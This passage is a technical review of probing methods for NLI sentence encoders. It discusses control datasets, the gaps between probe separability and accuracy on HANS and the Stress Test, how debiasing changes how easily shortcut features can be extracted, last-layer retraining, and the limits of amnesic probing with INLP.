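One objection to the control datasets is that they give the encoder no reason to erase tense either. If every training sentence is in the past tense, the encoder never has to treat past-tense and present-tense sentences alike, and training does not penalise the difference between "repaired" and "repairs" already present in GloVe. A constant property is therefore close to the best case for finding information that the task does not need. A property that varies at random, like c in the noise version, is a harder test, because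 the model has to give the same answer whether or not the property is present.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran that kind of test on image classifiers. They trained networks to recognise the shape, texture or colour of an object while the other two features varied independently of the label. Probes could decode many features from the upper layers of untrained networks. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, though probes still decoded the irrelevant ones with above-chance accuracy. This suggests that training partly suppresses irrelevant features that vary, but does not remove them.

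They also found that a useful feature can become harder to decode. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode after training, and in some layers shape was harder to decode than in the untrained network. A drop in probe accuracy therefore does not prove that a property was useless for the task. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that networks tend to represent simple features and features learned early more strongly than others, so the strength of a feature's encoding is a poor guide to the feature's importance.

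Ravichander and colleagues' figures indicate that NLI training also makes encoders lose some information. Their ordinary samples contained 43,000 to 102,000 pairs, while the word-vector experiment used all of MultiNLI. The LSTMs that started from GloVe had lower probe scores when trained on the full dataset in all nine comparisons. For the LSTM that keeps its final state, accuracy on subject number fell from 81.5% to 71.8%. CBOW's scores hardly changed. These are separate training runs, but the pattern resembles what Mehrafarin and colleagues found in BERT, where longer fine-tuning made word order harder to decode. The encoder seems to lose such information gradually as it trains on NLI, whether or not the property could have helped.

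Two recent studies of language models help explain why useless information can appear and persist. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated the training signals that lead a transformer to represent a feature. In a model that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello, probes could recover the state of squares that had no effect on the next legal move, though less accurately than that of squares that did. Predicting the immediate next move had no detectable influence on how the model learned these irrelevant squares. It learned them mainly through circuit sharing, which occurs because the model uses the same weights at every position in the sequence, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it is not. Sentence encoders also reuse their weights, so something similar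 could happen in NLI models, although the study did not test any.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied the public training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. At each checkpoint they found the directions that a probe used for a concept and measured how strongly the training loss depended on them, compared with the directions of a control probe. For parts of speech, this dependence peaked early in training and then declined, but remained positive, while probe accuracy, adjusted for memorisation, usually kept rising or levelled off. A probe's accuracy on a finished model is therefore a poor measure of how much the training loss still depends on what the probe finds.

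### Evidence from transformers

Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work. In the closest experiment with a transformer, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) probed BERT's CLS vector for the same three properties, among others. It measured compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

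| Version of BERT | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Pretrained | 3.05 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 2.38 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Pretraining accounts for all of the gain over random weights. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI then lowers compression, though barely for object number. The word-vector result was similar, with GloVe in place of BERT's pretraining. But Mendelson and Belinkov did not fine-tune BERT on control datasets, so we cannot tell from their figures whether BERT would retain tense equally well if tense were useless for the task.

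Their main experiment used nearly the reverse of a control dataset: it tested a property that is useful in the training data but that researchers want the model to stop relying on. NLI models often predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. HANS, a challenge set, contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then use its predictions to focus the main model's training on examples that the shortcut does not solve.

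With one of these methods, BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs with full word overlap but no entailment rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. Yet word overlap also became easier to extract from the CLS vector, with compression rising from 3.2 to 4.8 and probe accuracy from 88.8% to 93.6%. Every debiasing method tested on MultiNLI made word overlap easier to extract. From the probe scores alone, the debiased models would have seemed to rely more on the shortcut.

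This does not prove that the debiased models ignore word overlap, since a model might still need to detect it to treat such pairs more carefully. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed the effect for most debiasing methods but introduced one, DCT, that made several shortcuts harder to extract.

Durrani and colleagues found that the higher layers retained linguistic information after fine-tuning on RTE and two other tasks, but lost it after fine-tuning on MultiNLI and two others. They inferred that the information matters more for the first group of tasks. The control-dataset results make that inference unsafe, because they show that a model can encode information it does not need. The difference could also come from the amount of training, since RTE is far smaller than MultiNLI.

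### Positive results, negative results and the uses of probes

Ravichander and colleagues argue that when a property is suppressed during training, a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A model that keeps its accuracy after losing the property did not need it. If accuracy falls, the cause is unclear, because suppression may have damaged something else or made the task harder to learn. Their argument is not about failed probes, which, as *Excess Separability* notes, rule out only linear decodability at one point in the network.

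They tried this on the letter task by training a second classifier, the adversary, to detect c while training the LSTM to defeat it. They then used a separate classifier to test whether c was still decodable. In the uncorrelated version, the weakest setting reduced the separate classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 62.3%. The LSTM still solved the task perfectly, so it evidently had little need for c. In the noise version, suppression failed at every setting. The adversary did no better than guessing, but the separate classifier detected c at least 94% of the time, more often than without suppression. C was certainly useless in this version, so a failure to suppress a property is not evidence that the model needs it.

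Later papers often cite the 2021 version of Ravichander and colleagues' study for the general claim that decodability need not predict use. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), for example, cites it when discussing language models whose vectors reveal geometric relations that their answers do not reflect. The control datasets support only the narrower claim that an encoder can represent a property that its training task did not require. Ravichander and colleagues did not alter that property in a trained sentence encoder to see whether the labels changed. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead start with a task that a model cannot solve without grammatical number, and look for the encoding of number that BERT uses to solve it.

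Belinkov recommends control datasets for sentence properties, where control tasks are hard to apply, and thinks probes are better suited to relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted than to absolute claims about a representation's quality. Ravichander and colleagues think probes are also useful when someone plans to reuse an encoder's vectors for another task. A developer who wants to sort sentences by tense, for instance, needs to know whether the vectors encode tense, but not whether that information came from GloVe or from NLI training, or whether the original model used it.

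## When probes and the model's answers disagree

Rozanova and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct NLI-XY label from RoBERTa's CLS vector, and it was 16 points more accurate than the model's own classification head. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found much larger gaps on challenge sets. They concluded that the encoder's representations often contain the knowledge these sets test for, but the head fails to use it. Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models show the opposite mismatch. Their answers were less biased, but bias was easier to extract from their representations.

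### HANS and the Stress Test

The challenge set HANS comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They built it around three shortcuts that usually work on MultiNLI, each a special case of the one above it in the table:

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is … | MultiNLI training pairs for / against | A HANS pair on which this fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | 2,158 / 261 | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
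| An unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | 1,274 / 72 | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| A complete unit in the premise's parse tree (constituent) | 1,004 / 58 | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

For each shortcut, HANS has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. Three linguists labelled 97% of a sample correctly. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored at least 95% on the entailed pairs for each shortcut, but only 4% to 16% on the non-entailed pairs.

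The Stress Test covers a wider range of weaknesses. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, studied the errors of a strong sentence encoder on MultiNLI and generated new items for the main types of error. For three of the subsets, they added a trivially true statement to every pair in MultiNLI's development set, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The word-overlap subset adds "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, and the negation subset adds "and false is not true". The length subset adds "and true is true" five times to the end of each premise. A fourth subset, for numerical reasoning, has 7,596 pairs generated by rule from algebra problems.

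### A new boundary through the same vectors

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on MultiNLI or SNLI. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its CLS vectors for each challenge set. This classifier is a probe whose target is the correct NLI label. They call its accuracy linear separability. These are the results for BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, in per cent:

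| Test set | Model's own accuracy | Linear separability | Same, with shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Stress Test, numerical | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| Stress Test, negation | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| Stress Test, length | 82.3 | 80.3 | 47.7 |

BERT's 65.0% accuracy on HANS combines 97.7% on the entailed pairs with 32.4% on the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. The separability score of 95.6% covers both kinds of pair, so the fair comparison is with 65.0%. DistilBERT answered 35.1% of the numerical items correctly, barely above guessing, but the separability score for those items was 96.3%.

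Delbari and Pilehvar infer that the encoder separates the labels but the head's decision boundary is in the wrong place. In their plots of the vectors, most HANS pairs lie in the region that the head classifies as entailment, but the entailed and non-entailed pairs lie apart within it. They suggest that the boundary is misplaced because fine-tuning penalises errors only on MultiNLI pairs, so nothing corrects it where the HANS pairs fall.

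The shuffled-label control tests how much the probe can memorise. The numerical subset has equal numbers of all three labels, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should get about 33% of new items right. The reported 51.5% suggests that the control was scored on the same items the probe was trained on. Even so, memorisation raised accuracy only to 51.5%, so it cannot explain a score of 97.4%.

Shuffling the labels does not control for cues introduced by the way a test set was made, and the subsets differ in such cues. The negation and word-overlap subsets add the same words to every pair, whatever its label, so the probe cannot use those words to predict the label. Separability on these subsets is still 80.1% and 80.9% respectively, almost as high as on MultiNLI itself. For these two subsets, the evidence favours Delbari and Pilehvar's reading. The added words seem to move the vectors to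 where the head misclassifies them, without removing much of the information about the label.

An earlier experiment with a different model suggests the same thing. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, briefly fine-tuned MultiNLI models on a few challenge items. With only 100 items, a recurrent model called ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on each of these two subsets and stayed accurate on MultiNLI. They attribute the original failure to a lack of variety in the training data rather than a limitation of the model.

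### Solving the numerical items without arithmetic

The numerical items give the largest gap, but they are much weaker evidence because of how Naik and colleagues generated them. To make an entailed hypothesis, they changed a number in the premise and added "less than" or "more than", whichever made the sentence true. For example, 350 pounds of cement became "less than 750 pounds". To make a contradiction, they either changed the number without adding a phrase or kept the number and added one. To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair.

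Liu and colleagues found that three rules about where "more than" and "less than" appear correctly label 82% of the items. (Their description reverses premise and hypothesis compared with Naik and colleagues' procedure, but this does not affect the count.) The procedure implies a fourth rule, which should cover most of the remaining items:

| "More than" or "less than" appears in | Number | Label |
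| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sentence | Changed | Contradiction |
| Premise | Changed | Neutral |
| Hypothesis | Changed | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | Unchanged | Contradiction |

The procedure never generates a comparison in the wrong direction, such as "less than 200 pounds" for 350 pounds, so a probe does not need information about which number is larger. It only needs to detect which sentence contains the phrase and whether the number has changed, and a linear classifier can apply all four rules to those facts. A probe could therefore score 97.4% even if the encoder represents nothing about the size of numbers.

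In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical items after training on 100 of them, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. They think it unlikely that a model could learn numerical reasoning from so few examples, and suggest that ESIM learned rules specific to this test set.

### Templates in HANS

Such cues can also help a model solve HANS, though less easily. McCoy and colleagues retrained several models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates. One of them, the Decomposable Attention model, still averaged about 81% on HANS, although it has no information about word order. It labelled all the non-entailed constituent pairs correctly, because single words such as "unless" and "probably" distinguish many of them from the entailed ones. It reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, where word order is essential.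 BERT's separability of 95.6% therefore probably reflects some information about word order.

That information might still be specific to the templates. McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with some of the templates left out, six at a time, and tested it on those. Its accuracy on the omitted templates averages about 64%, compared with 100% when the training data included all 30. The results varied widely:

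| Omitted template | Example | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped, not entailed | "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 100 |
| Adverb, not entailed | "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | 84 |
| Preposition, entailed | "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | 3 |
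| Passive, entailed | "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | 0 |

In the last case, the training data still included passive premises from another template, all paired with non-entailed hypotheses. BERT probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. A linear classifier trained on vectors from all 30 templates could learn many such rules and score well on new pairs from the same templates.

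Delbari and Pilehvar do not report a test on held-out templates or a classifier that uses only the words. They plot the vectors of BERT before NLI training, but give no separability scores for it or for an encoder with random weights. The 95.6% shows that the labels of HANS pairs are decodable, but without these baselines we cannot tell how much of this is due to NLI training.

They also fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases on a dataset called QQP and tested it on PAWS, a challenge set made by scrambling words. Separability was only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels, so a fine-tuned encoder does not automatically separate the labels of every challenge set. This contrast with HANS does not rule out template cues in HANS, because PAWS may contain fewer of them.

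### Training size, random seeds and word overlap

Delbari and Pilehvar offer further evidence that separability reflects knowledge of the task. When they fine-tuned BERT on 5% to 100% of MultiNLI, separability on HANS rose along with accuracy on MultiNLI. This suggests that NLI training contributes to separability, but the increase need not come from better knowledge of entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov found that fine-tuning on MultiNLI also makes word overlap easier to extract, and better encoding of word matches might help a probe distinguish the HANS templates.

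Random seeds affect HANS accuracy much more than separability. One BERT model scored 67.6% on HANS and another 52.8%, but their separability scores were 95.5% and 95.0%. Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the difference in accuracy to the head, whose weights start at random. This is plausible, but a probe that relied on template cues could score equally well on both encoders.

They also tested whether the overlap shortcut causes the failures on HANS. They sorted the MultiNLI training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and kept equal numbers of the three labels in each bin. This left 235,000 of the 392,000 pairs. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, in per cent:

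| Training data | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full MultiNLI | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Balanced for overlap | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that balancing should have improved the overall result if the shortcut were the main problem. But balancing did reduce the bias, cutting the gap between entailed and non-entailed pairs from 65 points to 30. It did not improve BERT's ability to tell the two kinds apart.

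The balanced data also gave BERT few examples of how to judge pairs like those in HANS without the shortcut. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found that the bias towards entailment is almost entirely confined to pairs with full overlap. On non-entailed SNLI pairs, BERT's accuracy was 13.3% at full overlap but 83.0% when the overlap was between 80% and 100%. All HANS pairs have full overlap, but by McCoy and colleagues' count, MultiNLI has only 261 non-entailed training pairs of this kind. With equal numbers of all three labels, the balanced data can therefore contain at most about 390 full-overlap pairs.

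### Replacing the classification head

If the head causes the wrong answers, a better head should improve them without any change to the encoder. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on several image and text datasets in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In MultiNLI, negation words in the hypothesis are correlated with the contradiction label, so they divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains one. They then froze a fine-tuned BERT and trained a new head on a small set with the same number of pairs from each group.

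A new head alone raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with group labels, reached 77.7% on the worst group, so the new head achieved about three-quarters of that improvement. This is better evidence than separability on a challenge set, because the new head still has to label ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

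Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later found that the gains from retraining come mainly from training the new head on better-balanced data. When that data was no better balanced than the original, a retrained head on MultiNLI did no better than ordinary training. The claim about the encoder still holds, since balanced data could help only if the frozen vectors already held the necessary information. But the new head may still rely on shortcuts. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that, on medical data, the method could improve accuracy on the worst group while remaining susceptible to spurious correlations.

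### Less biased answers, more extractable bias

Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect three properties associated with shortcuts: full word overlap, a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise, and a hypothesis containing one of 27 negative words, such as "nobody" or "never". Half the probe's examples had the property and half did not. They compared ordinary BERT models with models trained by three debiasing methods, which differ in how they use the weak model's predictions:

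- **Debiased focal loss** multiplies the usual loss for each training pair by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, a pair with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and a pair with p = 0.4 has a weight of 0.36, so the second counts 36 times as much.
- **Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model gains little by repeating what the weak model already predicts.
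- **Confidence regularisation** trains the main model to match another model's predictions, after reducing their confidence on examples that the weak model finds easy.

The weak model was a classifier that used hand-picked overlap features, a BERT trained on a small sample, or TinyBERT, a very small model. The table below shows the results for the subsequence property on MultiNLI. Higher compression again means the property is easier to extract, and the last column gives accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs in HANS.

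| Training | Weak model | Compression | HANS accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | Small sample | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Product of experts, models trained together | TinyBERT | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Focal loss | Overlap features | 4.4 | 28.4 |
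| Focal loss | Small sample | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, models trained together | TinyBERT | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary one, and the property was easier to extract from all of them. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression for both overlap and subsequence. This is good evidence that stronger debiasing caused the increase, because only the strength of one method changed.

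The evidence that more successful methods expose more bias is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated improvement on challenge sets with extractability for seven combinations of property and dataset. The datasets included FEVER, which is for fact verification. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negative words on MultiNLI was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any of them to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

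Debiasing usually makes properties such as word overlap and negative words easier to extract, but accuracy can improve without this change. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of focal loss lowered compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, respectively, yet accuracy on HANS improved. For negative words on MultiNLI, some methods raised compression without improving accuracy on the harder test pairs.

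Debiasing does not make all information much easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov ran nine of Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks on the MultiNLI models. Average compression for tense was 2.52 in the debiased models and 2.38 in the ordinary one, and most of the other differences were also small.

One possible explanation is that debiased models use overlap in the opposite way, as a reason to doubt entailment. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.5% to 71.6%. Mendelson and Belinkov report accuracy only on non-entailed pairs, so their improvements may come partly from a similar shift towards answering "non-entailment". A linear head can lower the entailment score specifically for full-overlap pairs only if the vector encodes full overlap linearly. Training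 the model to make this correction would therefore make overlap easier to extract.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

When a probe succeeds where the model fails, the encoder may contain knowledge that the classification head misuses, or the probe may be relying on cues to how the test set was made. For HANS, researchers could distinguish these explanations by freezing BERT and training only a new head on MultiNLI plus pairs from some of the HANS templates. If the encoder represents entailment in a general form, the new head should also work on the omitted templates and remain accurate on MultiNLI. Repeating the experiment with a BERT without NLI training would show what that training added. For the numerical items, adding false comparisons would be enough, because the probe would then have to distinguish "less than 750" from "less than 200" when the premise gives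 350.

Testing whether the head uses overlap in the debiased models, and in which direction, requires removing overlap information from the CLS vector and passing the result to the head. Further probes cannot show this. If the head doesn't use overlap, its answers should stay the same. If it still partly follows the shortcut, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs should rise. If it uses overlap as a correction, accuracy on those pairs should fall, because the head would lack the information that determines when the correction applies.

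## Removing the information a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test of whether a model relies on the information a probe finds. They used the probe to locate the information in the vector, deleted it, and passed the altered vector to the rest of the model. If the model relies on the information, its answers should get worse.

### How amnesic probing works

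Applied to an NLI model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the model, collect its vectors for a set of sentence pairs, and train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and delete its directions as well. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the commonest value.
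4. Pass the altered vectors to the classification head and measure its accuracy.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). One round is rarely enough, because another classifier can usually still recover the property from other directions.

If a probe relies on a single direction w, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

x′ = x − (w·x)w,

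where w·x measures how far the vector x extends along w. After several rounds, the altered vector is x′ = Px, with

P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ).

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Rᵢ keeps only the part of the vector along the directions found in round i.

Suppose a vector had just two numbers, the first for the lexical relation and the second for monotonicity. Replacing "raspberries" with "fruit" gives (3, 2) in the upward context "I ate …" and (3, −2) in the downward context "I did not eat any …". A monotonicity probe would find w = (0, 1), and deleting that direction turns both vectors into (3, 0). The head must then give both pairs the same label, although only the first is an entailment.

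Deleting any directions might lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also delete the same number of random directions. They conclude that the model used the property only if deleting the probe's directions lowers accuracy more. As another check, they give the model the correct values of the property as extra input and retrain the final layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

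They tested BERT's ability to predict words from its final layer. The words were visible in the input, so its accuracy started at 94%. The last two columns give accuracy after each kind of deletion, in per cent:

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe's directions | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
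| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. But the more directions the procedure deleted for a property, the more BERT's accuracy fell, without exception. Phrase boundaries may have seemed unimportant because the procedure deleted so few directions for them.

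### A test with a known answer

To find out whether the method itself works, Rozanova and colleagues tried it on NLI-XY, where monotonicity and the lexical relation together determine the correct label. They altered the final layer's CLS vector, deleting each property separately, then both together by treating every combination of values as its own class. As a final check, they deleted the correct entailment label itself. The table gives the change in accuracy on NLI-XY, in percentage points:

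| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Lexical relation | Monotonicity | Both | Entailment label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 79.8 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, two rounds of extra training | 80.0–80.2 | +0.11 | 0.00 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 57.2–57.4 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI then HELP | 45.5–46.0 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0.00 |
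| BERT, SNLI | 49.0–50.7 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0.00 |

The reasoning behind amnesic probing implies that the first model uses neither of the only two properties that matter. Rozanova and colleagues think this is unlikely.

The results for the separate properties have a simpler explanation. A linear head cannot combine monotonicity with the lexical relation, so the encoder may have combined them in an earlier layer. The final vector would then contain a direction for the resulting label, along with traces of the two properties, which the head does not use. Deleting those traces would not change the answers, even though the model had used both properties to reach them.

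This cannot explain the last two columns. Each combination of monotonicity and lexical relation has only one correct label, so fully deleting the combinations should delete the label too. Yet in the second model, deleting the combinations lowered performance by 1.67 points, while deleting the label lowered it by 16.53. At least the first deletion must have left information that the head could use.

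The label check is the more damaging result because it does not depend on how the model reaches its answers. A model that answers 80% of pairs correctly must have information about the correct label in some form. In the first model, deleting the label reduced a probe's accuracy on it from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the head still answered 78.2% of the pairs correctly. The head therefore still had access to information that the probe could no longer find. If deletion can miss information about the label, it can also miss information about monotonicity, so unchanged accuracy after deletion does not show that the model ignores a property.

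The check is not very informative for the two BERT models. Their label probes scored only 42% and 47% before any deletion, so there was hardly any linear information about the label to remove.

### Why the deletions had so little effect

Rozanova and colleagues mainly suspect that INLP deleted too few directions to change accuracy. Monotonicity has two values here and the lexical relation has three, so each round of INLP deletes only a few directions from a 1,024-dimensional vector. Deleting a few random directions never changed accuracy either. The random control cannot distinguish an unused property from a failed deletion when so few directions are deleted, because accuracy stays the same in both cases.

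The number of directions is only part of the explanation, because deleting a single direction would be enough to change the head's answers if the head depended on it. The small number matters only if the vector also encodes the same information elsewhere.

There is good evidence of such redundancy in NLI models. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split the fourth-layer vectors of a BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI into two halves and estimated how much information each held about a word's depth in the parse tree. One held 2.3 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) and the other 2.7, while the whole vector held only 2.8, so most of the information was in both. If a probe learns to rely on one copy and the model relies on the other, changing the probe's copy has no effect on the model's output. Tucker and colleagues address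 this by hiding random parts of the vector while they train the probe, which forces it to learn from every copy.

INLP should handle this problem too, since each new probe can find a copy that the previous one missed. Redundancy can therefore explain the NLI-XY results only if there were copies that none of the probes found. The probes might have missed them because the vector encodes them nonlinearly, or because the probes had too few examples to find them.

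Nonlinear copies would matter only if the head could use them. Rozanova and colleagues dismiss this possibility because they say the head is linear. Devlin and colleagues' formula for BERT has a single matrix, but the widely used Hugging Face implementations add a nonlinear step. RoBERTa's classification head multiplies the CLS vector by one matrix, applies tanh to each resulting number, and then applies the final matrix. BERT's code has a similar step, called the pooler, between the last layer's CLS vector and the final matrix. Whether BERT's head was linear in this experiment therefore depends on whether the researchers altered the vector before or after the pooler.

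RoBERTa's head is a small neural network, so it could use information that no linear probe detects. The head could also combine monotonicity and the lexical relation on its own. This might explain how it kept its 78.2% accuracy after the label probe had failed. If the head had been linear, its weights would have been a linear classifier that succeeded where the probe did not. But the results do not prove that the head used nonlinear information, since the probes may have missed some linear information. Repeating the deletion after the tanh step would help settle this, because the head applies only one more matrix after that point.

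Accuracy is also a crude measure of whether the answers changed. When Rozanova and colleagues deleted both properties from the BERT model trained on SNLI and HELP, its accuracy rose by 13.68 points to 59.4%. Always answering "non-entailment" would score 59.5% on the test portion, so the model may have begun giving that answer almost every time. If so, the deletion changed many answers without improving the model's reasoning. Accuracy could also stay the same because corrections and new errors cancelled out. Counting the answers that changed would reveal the changes in both cases.

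### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, which they call mnestic probing. It uses the directions found by INLP but deletes everything else:

x′ = (I − P)x = (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)x.

In the two-number example, keeping only the monotonicity direction turns (3, 2) into (0, 2) and (3, −2) into (0, −2). The head receives no information about the lexical relation but can still distinguish the contexts. The researchers add the directions back in the order the probes found them and record the head's accuracy after each round. Accuracy is bound to recover eventually, so the evidence is how much faster it recovers than when random directions are added back.

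Accuracy rose sharply as soon as Rozanova and colleagues restored the first directions for the entailment label or for the combination of both properties, and almost as sharply for the lexical relation. Restoring the monotonicity directions raised accuracy only a little faster than restoring random ones, an effect they consider too weak to show that monotonicity is critical to the head.

The random comparison is noisy. As few as three random directions sometimes gave the head its full original accuracy, while other random choices gave much lower accuracy. A single random baseline could therefore make a property look important or irrelevant by chance. The steady rise in accuracy with the probe's directions is more convincing than any one score, but the evidence would be stronger with a range of results from many random choices.

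Rapid recovery in mnestic probing shows that the head can use the restored directions, whereas a drop in performance after amnesic deletion would show that it needs them. In a redundant vector, the lexical relation could easily pass the first test and fail the second, as it did here. The weak result for monotonicity is also hard to interpret. A downward context does not determine the label by itself, so even a head that used monotonicity correctly might gain little from receiving it alone.

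### Damage to information that the model does use

Rozanova and colleagues' results cast doubt on the conclusion that a model doesn't use a property if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, challenge the conclusion that a drop in accuracy after removal shows the model used the property.

The argument assumes conditions that favour the probe. The vector stores the property and the information needed for the main task in separate numbers, and the property's own numbers are enough to predict it perfectly. Even so, a probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, can rely partly on the task's numbers. This happens when the task information also separates the property's values among those nearest examples, because giving the task's numbers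 some weight then increases the margin without improving accuracy.

For example, let the first number in a vector be evidence of contradiction and the second show whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The head uses only the first number and answers "contradiction" when it is positive. The ideal probe for negation would use w = (0, 1), but because negation and contradiction often occur together, the trained probe finds w = (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction has these effects on two contradictory pairs:

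| Pair | Before | After | Head's answer after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction with a negation word | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | Not a contradiction |
| Contradiction without one | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | Contradiction |

The head's answer did not depend on negation before the deletion, but now it does. Kumar and colleagues prove that deleting each new direction shortens the vectors, so enough rounds of deletion can destroy all the information in them. In this example, a second round would leave only (0, 0).

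To see whether this happens in a real NLI model, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI to decide whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. The property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". To get a model that did not use negation, they trained it only on pairs that all had the same value of that property, as in Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets. They then ran INLP on datasets in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees.

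This model did not rely on negation, so removing information about negation should have made no difference. But whenever negation and the label were correlated, enough rounds of INLP reduced the model to guessing. Anyone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded from this drop that the model relied on negation.

As with the control datasets, training on a single value did not require the model to become insensitive to negation, so negation may still have had some influence. The same procedure did much less harm on uncorrelated data, which suggests that this remaining influence was not the main cause of the damage.

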